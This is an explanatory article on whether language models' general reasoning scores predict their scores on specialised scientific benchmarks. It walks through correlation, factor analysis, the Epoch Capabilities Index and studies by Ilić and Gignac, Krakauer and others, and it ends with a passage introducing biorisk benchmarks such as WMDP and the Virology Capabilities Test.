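# Does general reasoning ability predict how language models score on specialised scientific benchmarks?

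## What is compared, and how to read a correlation between benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. Some benchmarks need almost no specialist knowledge, while others cover a single scientific field, such as virology. Models that do well on general benchmarks tend to do well on specialised ones too, and researchers disagree about why. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. But in *SciCustom* (2026), which looked at 11 narrow scientific tasks, neither general instruction-following benchmarks nor broad science benchmarks reliably reproduced the rankings from expert-written tests.

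The question matters in practice because specialised tests are slow to build. Contracted experts who held or were working towards PhDs wrote many of the tasks in the biology benchmark *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), and reviewers sent questions back through several rounds of revision. If general scores predicted specialised ones, developers and governments could anticipate a model's scientific capabilities, including hazardous ones, before anyone had built or run the relevant test. Regulators already use benchmarks to judge capabilities under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which counts a model with "high impact capabilities" as a systemic risk (quoted in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

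For now, developers test for hazards directly. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested the language model CWM on questions about faulty laboratory protocols and on 101 text-only questions about practical virology. On the protocol questions, CWM scored at or below open models of similar capability. This comparison assumes some link between general and specialised scores, because it treats a result as worrying only if it exceeds what similarly capable models achieve. On the virology questions, CWM again did no better than other open models, but its score was still high, roughly matching the human expert baseline.

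### Kinds of task

The best-known general reasoning tests are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In a much simplified version, red-blue-blue becomes blue-blue-red and green-red-blue becomes blue-red-green. The rule is to reverse the row, so yellow-yellow-red becomes red-yellow-yellow. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the puzzles require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and no language or knowledge of the world. They can still be hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds for one from its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

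A knowledge task depends mainly on recalling the facts of a field. An easy example is asking whether the influenza virus has a DNA or an RNA genome (it has RNA). Psychologists similarly distinguish *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, the use of what one has already learnt. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that most current evaluations measure crystallised intelligence.

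Procedure tasks concern how to carry out, plan or correct scientific work. For example, a student loads DNA samples into an agarose gel, runs the current for forty minutes and sees no bands under ultraviolet light, not even those of the size marker. The task is to identify the step missing from the protocol, which is staining the DNA. The protocol questions in LABBench2 are similar. Experts introduce an error into a real protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and describe the failed result that would follow. To answer, a model needs some facts and has to reason from a symptom back to a cause, so procedure tasks partly overlap with knowledge tasks.

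GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used science benchmarks, tests both reasoning and knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the full GPQA set as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and scored 34%, while people with or working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions that non-experts fail selects at least partly for specialist knowledge, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an entry in a UK government library of tests, is labelled "Knowledge". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead stresses the deep, multi-step reasoning that the questions demand. Both descriptions are fair, so if GPQA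 Diamond correlates with a biology benchmark, the reason may be that both test the same biology knowledge rather than general reasoning.

A benchmark score is also only indirect evidence of the ability behind it. Kearns borrows two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a virology benchmark correlated as strongly with history trivia as with a second virology benchmark, the scores would be no evidence of a separate virological ability. Even benchmarks in the same field can agree only weakly. In materials science, *SciCustom* found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between two expert-written benchmarks.

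### Correlation, explained variation and components

Pearson's correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The example below uses five invented models.

| Model | General test | Specialised benchmark | General: distance from mean | Specialised: distance from mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
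| A | 20 | 30 | -20 | -10 | 200 |
| B | 30 | 20 | -10 | -20 | 200 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | +10 | +20 | 200 |
| E | 60 | 50 | +20 | +10 | 200 |

The products add up to 800. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,000 on each test, so the coefficient is 800 divided by the square root of 1,000 × 1,000, or 0.8. The calculation uses only distances from the mean, so the general level of the scores doesn't affect the result. Laurent and colleagues found accuracy 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on its easier predecessor, but a drop of the same number of points for every model would not change any correlation.

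R squared is the share of the variation in one score that a fitted line accounts for. On the best-fitting line for these models, a general score of 40 corresponds to a specialised score of 40, and each additional point of general score corresponds to 0.8 more points of specialised score.

| Model | General test | Specialised: predicted | Specialised: actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 30 | +6 |
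| B | 30 | 32 | 20 | -12 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| E | 60 | 56 | 50 | -6 |

A residual is the difference between an actual score and the score the line predicts. The squared residuals sum to 360, against 1,000 for the squared distances from the mean, so the line leaves 36% of the variation unexplained and R squared is 0.64. With a single predictor, R squared is the square of Pearson's *r*. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* (Miot, 2018) gives the example of a coefficient of 0.7, which corresponds to 49% of the variation. Squaring the coefficient is a useful habit because 0.7 sounds as if it explains more than half.

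Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It suits relationships in which one score always rises with the other, but not in a straight line, as in this second invented set.

| Model | General test | Specialised benchmark | Rank on general test | Rank on specialised benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| G | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
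| H | 30 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| I | 40 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| J | 50 | 80 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1, while Pearson's is 0.88. Epoch AI uses ranks because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly near the bottom, climb faster in the middle, and flatten near the top, so the relationship between two benchmarks of different difficulty is rarely a straight line. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps, so the increase from 30 to 80 counts no more than the increase from 2 to 4.

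A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For models A to E, whose scores are equally spread on both tests, the first component gives each test a weight of about 0.71. A second component, uncorrelated with the first, has weights of 0.71 and -0.71.

| Model | General: distance from mean | Specialised: distance from mean | First component | Second component |
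|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -20 | -10 | -21 | -7 |
| B | -10 | -20 | -21 | +7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +10 | +20 | +21 | -7 |
| E | +20 | +10 | +21 | +7 |

The first component separates strong models from weak ones and captures 90% of the variation. The second separates models that do relatively better on the general test from those that do relatively better on the specialised one. One component would still capture half the variation if the two tests were equally spread and uncorrelated, so analysts often compare the components they find with those from random data with the same number of models and tests.

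Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, assumes that each score equals the model's level on some hidden factor, multiplied by a number called a loading, plus an error specific to that test. If one hidden factor accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks, it is called a *general factor*. Principal components have no error term, so they mix measurement error with whatever the tests share. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also reduces many benchmarks to one number per model, which Epoch AI links to each benchmark by an S-shaped curve. None of these methods shows what the number represents. A general factor is a pattern in the scores, and an underlying ability is one possible explanation for it.

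### Ceilings and the range of models

The correlation between two benchmarks can vary greatly depending on which models are included. Across all five models, A to E, it is 0.8, but it falls to 0.5 when the two weakest are dropped, leaving C, D and E. Without the large differences between weak and strong models, small mismatches between the strong models' scores on the two benchmarks have more effect on the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, whose intelligence may appear to matter little for later success because it varies so little within the group.

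The correlation between two benchmarks depends on the range of models compared. Epoch AI notes that the evaluation group METR has estimated the length of task that models can complete for systems from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank in the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks can rank some models differently within so narrow a range. Neither range gives the true correlation, because they suit different questions. A wide range helps show whether both scores have risen over the years, and a narrow range helps show whether the better reasoner of two current models is also better at virology. Kearns adds that models are not a random sample, since companies may release only those that did well in internal tests.

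A ceiling effect restricts the range of scores from above. When most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and due in large part to chance or flawed questions. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, mathematically gifted participants averaged 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic subtest, and the study warns that this subtest's correlations with the others probably understate the real relationships. GPQA scores are now near the ceiling among the strongest models, and Epoch AI calls the benchmark "clearly saturated". It can still separate older and smaller models, so a low correlation between GPQA and a harder biology test is more likely to result from the ceiling when only the strongest models are compared than when the group is mixed.

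### Why two benchmarks might agree

One explanation for a correlation between benchmarks is a single shared ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an extreme form of this as the "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In that world, if a developer trained an existing model further on virology alone, any training that raised its virology score would also raise its scores in chemistry and on abstract puzzles. This cannot be literally true, because a model can't work out by reasoning the name of a protein it has never come across. In a milder and more plausible version, facts are specific to a field but the skill of using them is common to all fields, so the virology training produces a large gain in virology and a smaller one elsewhere.

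Another explanation for the correlation is that the scores have common causes. Larger models trained on more data tend to score higher on most benchmarks, as do newer models. Models in the same family (from one developer, with a shared architecture, training data or ancestry) may also have similar strengths. Kearns argues that size affects scores so strongly that the "capabilities" extracted by standard statistics are often proxies for size. If size improves virology recall and puzzle-solving separately, the extra virology training should affect only the virology score, because it changes neither the model's size nor its ancestry. Size could also improve both through a shared ability, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

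Or developers may train for everything at once. In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each need their own work, and developers do that work because customers want all of them. Here again, the virology training improves only virology. AI has produced examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Preparation for the tests can also add to the agreement between scores. A developer may train a model on material like a benchmark's questions (test-task training), or the questions and answers may end up in the training data (contamination), and either can raise many public scores together.

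Training in one field therefore helps to distinguish a shared ability from the other two explanations, common causes and broad training, but those two predict the same result as each other. Comparing models of the same size and date can separate them. If size and date fully explain the correlation, it should disappear among such models. If broad training explains it, it should persist where some developers have put more work than others into training across many fields, and disappear on a test that nobody prepared for. Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would skew the sample.

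### Holding a third variable fixed

Partial correlation is the usual statistical tool for common causes. It gives the correlation that remains between two scores after one removes from each whatever a third variable predicts. NIST's *Partial Correlation*, from the US standards agency, gives the formula for variables 1 and 2 with variable 3 held fixed:

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

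Suppose that a general test and a specialised benchmark correlate at 0.85, and that each correlates at 0.90 with release date. The partial correlation, which controls for release date, is (0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.21. Miot would class the original correlation as strong and this one as negligible. The shared variation falls from 72% to about 4%. With thirty models, 0.21 would not differ significantly from zero under the test that NIST gives alongside the formula.

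The partial correlation is sensitive to its inputs. It would have been 0.58 if each benchmark had correlated with release date at 0.80 instead of 0.90. When all the correlations are high, a modest error in one of them can change the conclusion. With only a few dozen models, such errors are quite possible.

A low correlation after holding release date fixed can also be read in more than one way. Release date is a proxy for whatever developers improved over time. If they improved a shared ability, holding the date fixed removes much of the variation in that ability, which is what the comparison is meant to study. The remaining correlation measures only whether, among models of the same age, those that reason better also do better in the specialised field.

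### Correlation, prediction and cause

Discussions of benchmarks often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that scores correlate, and a table of past results can establish this for the models it includes. Miot warns that such a finding does not carry over to other ranges or populations, and next year's models are likely to fall outside this year's range.

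The claim that a general score predicts a new model's specialised score goes further than reporting a correlation. To test it, researchers fit the relation on some models, apply it to others not used in the fitting, preferably later ones, and report how many points the predictions miss by. They should also compare these errors with those of a simpler method, such as predicting from release date alone. The correlation among the invented models was 0.8, but the errors for two of the five were 12 points, which could be the difference between falling short of human experts and surpassing them.

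The claim that raising general ability *causes* the specialised score to rise is stronger still. Only an intervention can test it well, by changing a model's general ability while keeping its exposure to the field the same, and measuring both. General scores can predict specialised scores without any such cause. If developers keep improving puzzle-solving and virology together through separate efforts, puzzle scores will keep predicting virology scores. The prediction would fail if a developer stopped improving both, for instance by removing virology papers from the training data. That model might keep its general scores and lose much of its virology knowledge, so a line fitted to ordinary models would overestimate what it knows.

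## The general factor in large collections of benchmark scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Such tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models in their 2023 preprint, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The 2024 journal version uses scores they downloaded in March of that year from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results.

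Many of the 3,862 models in the download were slight variations of one another, and counting them separately could have inflated the correlations. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies with a clustering algorithm, then treated two models as duplicates if they had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable weights of a neural network). This left 591 models. Looser filters, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

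One study compared language models on 12 tests, nine of them assembled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

Of the 12 benchmarks, the closest to a specialised science benchmark was a group of MMLU questions on health, including medical genetics and clinical knowledge. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.75 with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and at 0.98 with scores on questions about international law, business ethics and philosophy. The health questions ranked models almost exactly as the law and ethics questions did, so by the standard of discriminant validity, which Kearns borrows from psychology, the health scores are not evidence of a separate medical ability. The shared multiple-choice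 format probably contributes to this agreement, but it can't explain the correlation with GSM8K, where models have to produce the answer themselves.

The figure of 66% depends on a statistical model that Ilić and Gignac chose after they had seen the data. They had expected a general factor above four narrower ones, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor fitted poorly. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor, a weaker factor common to the knowledge and reading tests, and three links between pairs of very similar tests. The weaker factor had an average loading of 0.50, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the knowledge and reading tests, beyond what the general factor explains.

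The general factor was also stronger than the one psychologists find in people, partly because language models can answer thousands of questions and longer tests measure more reliably. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63. All of the tests were also verbal or mathematical, whereas intelligence tests for people include spatial problems.

### Intelligence or achievement

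Ilić and Gignac distinguish intelligence, which shows in unfamiliar problems, from achievement, which is expertise gained through training, and they do not claim to have found general intelligence. One of their examples is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that IBM had built Watson for that quiz and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. Either intelligence or achievement could produce a general factor. If developers train their better models more thoroughly in every subject, achievement in all of them will rise together.

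The 12 tests could not settle the question because none measured fluid reasoning well. Ilić and Gignac chose three for that purpose, but two of them were mathematics tests. In the third, HellaSwag, the model picks which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene. A mix of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the strongest loading on the general factor, 0.96, and these questions require both learnt methods and reasoning.

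An earlier and much smaller study reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023, and many were versions of GPT-3. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the scores better than one:

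| Factor | Share of variation | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Answering questions about a passage from Wikipedia |
| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the next word of ordinary text |
| Reasoning | 17% | Solving arithmetic word problems |

WikiFact, a test of factual recall, had a loading of 0.82 on comprehension and 0.26 on reasoning, so recalling facts and reasoning were at least partly separate in these early models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (-0.50). A single ability could not produce that pattern, because anything that raised it would improve both reasoning and language modelling.

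The number of factors, three, is uncertain because 29 models are very few for a factor analysis of 27 tasks and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index for which Ilić and Gignac require 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks the same way.

The three factors are also correlated, so they don't rule out a general factor above them. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22. The correlation between language modelling and reasoning disappears when comprehension is held fixed, because the numerator of the partial correlation, 0.22 − 0.43 × 0.51, is almost exactly zero. One higher factor, nearly identical to comprehension, would therefore reproduce all three correlations. This is only one interpretation, and the confidence intervals are wide (−0.14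 to 0.53 for the correlation of 0.22). Comprehension also correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, which fits Kearns's objection that such factors may stand for model size.

### Newer models and harder benchmarks

The models in both studies are now old, and the tests were easy by current standards. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and 10 harder benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They used *parallel analysis*, which compares the factors in the data with those in random data of the same size. Only one factor was worth keeping, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains.

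| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
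| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in the style of MMLU | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Conversations in which the model uses tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert-written questions | 0.768 | 59% |

If the benchmarks shared only one factor, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings on it. That product is 0.87 for GPQA Diamond and SciCode, and 0.72 for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

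GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has the highest loading, possibly because it requires both knowledge and reasoning, so a model needs to be good all round to do well on it. Knowledge alone probably isn't the reason, because MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam also require a lot of it and have lower loadings. Still, because a science benchmark contributes so much to the general factor, the factor doesn't measure reasoning separately from scientific knowledge. The list also has no benchmark confined to one scientific field, such as virology or laboratory protocols. It therefore shows that scores on broad, popular benchmarks correlate with each other, but not whether scores on a narrow one would correlate with them.

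Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence in which the solver finds the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. This could mean that abstract visual reasoning is separate from the general factor, but the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 covers only six models and depends heavily on one of them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, while the others scored between 5% and 10%. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65 over five models, which is not significantly different from zero. The correlation with the standard benchmarks may be weak because poor vision hid the models' reasoning ability, as some of them described shapes that were not in the pictures.

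### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though 58% of the entries were missing. He then divided the models into four periods and calculated principal components for each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

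| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models separated the ability to search for a solution from the breadth of what a model can recall. He warns, though, that the fall to 64% cannot be tested statistically with only four models and four benchmarks.

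The 64% for the last period is compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none at all, because it comes from only four models. For the seven models of mid-2024, he shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks. The first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance produces components that large even more often with four models.

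Ceiling effects could also explain the fall. By late 2024, the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, and Krakauer notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

A somewhat better comparison adds GPQA Diamond and uses seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share falls from 92% to 77%, which Krakauer attributes to developers taking different paths, such as specialising in code or changing model architecture. His permutation tests show that a general component exists in both periods, but not that the two shares differ by more than chance. Another test finds a significant change in early 2024. But it compares values from overlapping sets of models, and he cautions that it cannot fully separate a change in structure from a trend over time. When he pools all the models with complete scores on the four original benchmarks,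 the first component's share never falls below 90%.

Krakauer also examines what remains after removing the general component. Using 19 models and five benchmarks, he finds a mean correlation of -0.24 between the residuals, and infers that progress in one skill comes partly at the expense of another. This average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the arithmetic alone would produce almost the same number. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it makes each model's residuals add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it elsewhere. If the residuals are equally spread across benchmarks, their mean correlation must then be about -0.25.

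Pairs of benchmarks that depart from that average can still be informative. The residuals for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. This suggests that some models are relatively good at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures, but the difference is small, since the second component accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

Models' general improvement over time inflates the general factor but does not account for most of it. Across the same 19 models, the first component explains 90% of the variation in the raw scores. When Krakauer fits a straight line of scores against release date for each benchmark and analyses only the deviations from that line, the share drops to 77%.

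### Agreement between pairs of benchmarks

Epoch AI uses a simpler method, comparing benchmarks two at a time. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in a set where every pair of benchmarks has at least five models in common. Its page on the analysis gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, and reverses two of the results in one paragraph. Epoch AI's summary post gives 15 benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

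Benchmarks in the same category correlate only slightly better (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68). We would expect a larger gap if mathematics and coding depended on separate abilities. But Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so no category represents a science. The 0.68 figure might not hold between a reasoning test and a test of laboratory protocols, which fewer developers may have prepared for.

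Some of the individual correlations are also very imprecise. If two benchmarks rank five models in the same order, their rank correlation is 1, and swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it to 0.9. Two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for summarising each model in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to deal with the fact that few models take the same tests. A plain average would punish a model that had taken only hard ones. Epoch AI instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. In its standard form the curve is

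expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In this invented example, s is 0.1 for both benchmarks.

| Capability of model | Easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
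| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

In practice, only the scores are available, and the fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. This works because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another with the same slope. The curve places the model 10 points above the difficulty of the first and 10 points below that of the second, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder than the first. A model that has taken only the first benchmark can then be compared with one that has taken only the second.

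The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a general score.

Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can also prepare models for well-known benchmarks, which would make the ECI overstate their capability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

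### The circularity of comparing an index with its inputs

The ECI has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's matrix, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the ECI is calculated from these same benchmarks, so each correlation partly compares a benchmark with itself. The 0.90 is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence for a general factor than the correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

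A simplified case shows how much difference this makes. If 15 benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73 and the index were their plain average, each benchmark would correlate with the index at 0.86, or at 0.84 if the index left that benchmark out. Most of the rise above 0.73 is legitimate, because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single benchmarks. With only four benchmarks, the two figures would be 0.89 and 0.81, so the circular part would be much larger. The ECI is not a plain average, and the number of benchmarks varies from model to model, so the size of the effect in the real data is unknown. Recalculating the index without each benchmark in turn would remove the effect.

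The ECI's inputs include GPQA Diamond, which also complicates comparisons with specialised science benchmarks. A new chemistry benchmark would not be an input, so comparing its scores with the ECI would not be directly circular, but some of the correlation could still come from chemistry knowledge that both GPQA Diamond and the new benchmark test. Measuring how well general *reasoning* predicts chemistry scores would require an index without science questions.

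### A second dimension that separates Claude models

The ECI allows for only one dimension of ability. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index to see how much that leaves out. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, and GPQA Diamond again had the highest, at 0.30.

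The figure of half for Epoch AI's data is much lower than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found or the 90% in Krakauer's five benchmarks. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI's tests are more varied. They include video questions, tasks in which a model operates a graphical desktop, and the factory-building game *Factorio*, none of which appears in the other two sets. A general factor depends partly on which benchmarks researchers include.

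Missing scores make the exact share uncertain. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight results and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a model did well on the tests it had taken, the models most similar to it probably did well too, so its estimated scores would tend to be high. This could make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

The second component was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to tests of independent computer use, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to a visual physics test, video questions and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude", which led to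 the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the "contingent" world, in which each ability has to be developed separately, over the "deep" world, in which a single ability underlies them all. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and on tasks that models carry out independently, and its models became very good at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on everything, that work should have raised the mathematics scores just as much.

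The argument works against the extreme version of the deep world, in which developers can improve only one thing. It is much weaker against the milder version, in which models have a shared skill and developers add training in particular fields, because that version also predicts that each developer's models will have their own strengths and weaknesses. The contingent world does not require a Claude component. If every company worked on the same long list of abilities to serve the same customers, their models would have similar profiles, and the first component would be as large as it is now.

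The component could also have causes other than Anthropic's priorities. Two of its large negative weights are on visual tests, so weaker image processing in Claude models might explain part of it. The label came after the result, so the natural next step would be to check whether the same component appears in newer models. Epoch AI does not regard the component as very strong evidence. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though even this is compatible with good transfer between fields. The component is of little use for scientific benchmarks in any case, because none of the seven tests that dominate it is a science test.

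Epoch AI argues that in the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and broad progress will last only as long as the money for training data and computing power does. General scores might then keep rising while scores in a neglected scientific field did not.

### A study of legal reasoning and rationality

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, June 2025) appears to contradict the overall pattern. It reported no significant correlation between language models' legal reasoning and their general rationality. Six models answered 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, covering seven areas of law, and 240 reasoning questions of the kind psychologists use to expose errors in human judgement. One type of reasoning question asks whether a man is more likely to be a professor, or a professor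 who also plays the piano. The first must be at least as likely, because every professor who plays the piano is a professor.

The correlations ranged from -0.11 to 0.29, and Alsagheer and colleagues concluded that specialised and general abilities are disconnected. But they calculated a separate correlation within each model. The usual question is whether models that reason better also do better in law, which requires a comparison across models. The general level of ChatGPT-4's scores, for example, has no effect on the correlation within ChatGPT-4.

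Each correlation also uses very few data points. The paper does not give the number, but its significance levels are consistent with seven per model, which matches the seven areas of law. It is unclear why a score in contract law should be paired with any particular rationality score. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss many strong relationships.

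The paper's table of average scores allows the more useful comparison:

| Model | Law | Rationality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 64.57 | 61.29 |
| Claude | 59.57 | 67.29 |
| Llama | 55.58 | 38.43 |
| Gemini | 41.71 | 34.43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 36.86 | 38.71 |
| Mistral | 36.51 | 31.84 |

Across the six models, the two columns correlate at about 0.83. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.98, so the study is only weak evidence for a general factor, though it is not evidence against one.

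## Biology knowledge, laboratory protocols and a trial in a real laboratory

The benchmark collections used to identify the general factor included no test confined to one scientific field. Biology has many such tests because developers and governments worry that language models could help people make biological weapons, and several organisations have built benchmarks to measure that risk. Some test knowledge of textbook facts, some require the model to diagnose a failed experiment, and some require it to write working instructions for a laboratory robot. If a single ability explained all of these scores, the same models should score highest on every kind of test.

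### Textbook facts and bench skills

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three benchmarks that developers use to judge biological risk. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, covers research tasks such as interpreting figures, handling DNA sequences and designing protocols, and draws on published information. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Epoch AI considers the VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two, partly because someone trying to work with a virus would need this practical knowledge.

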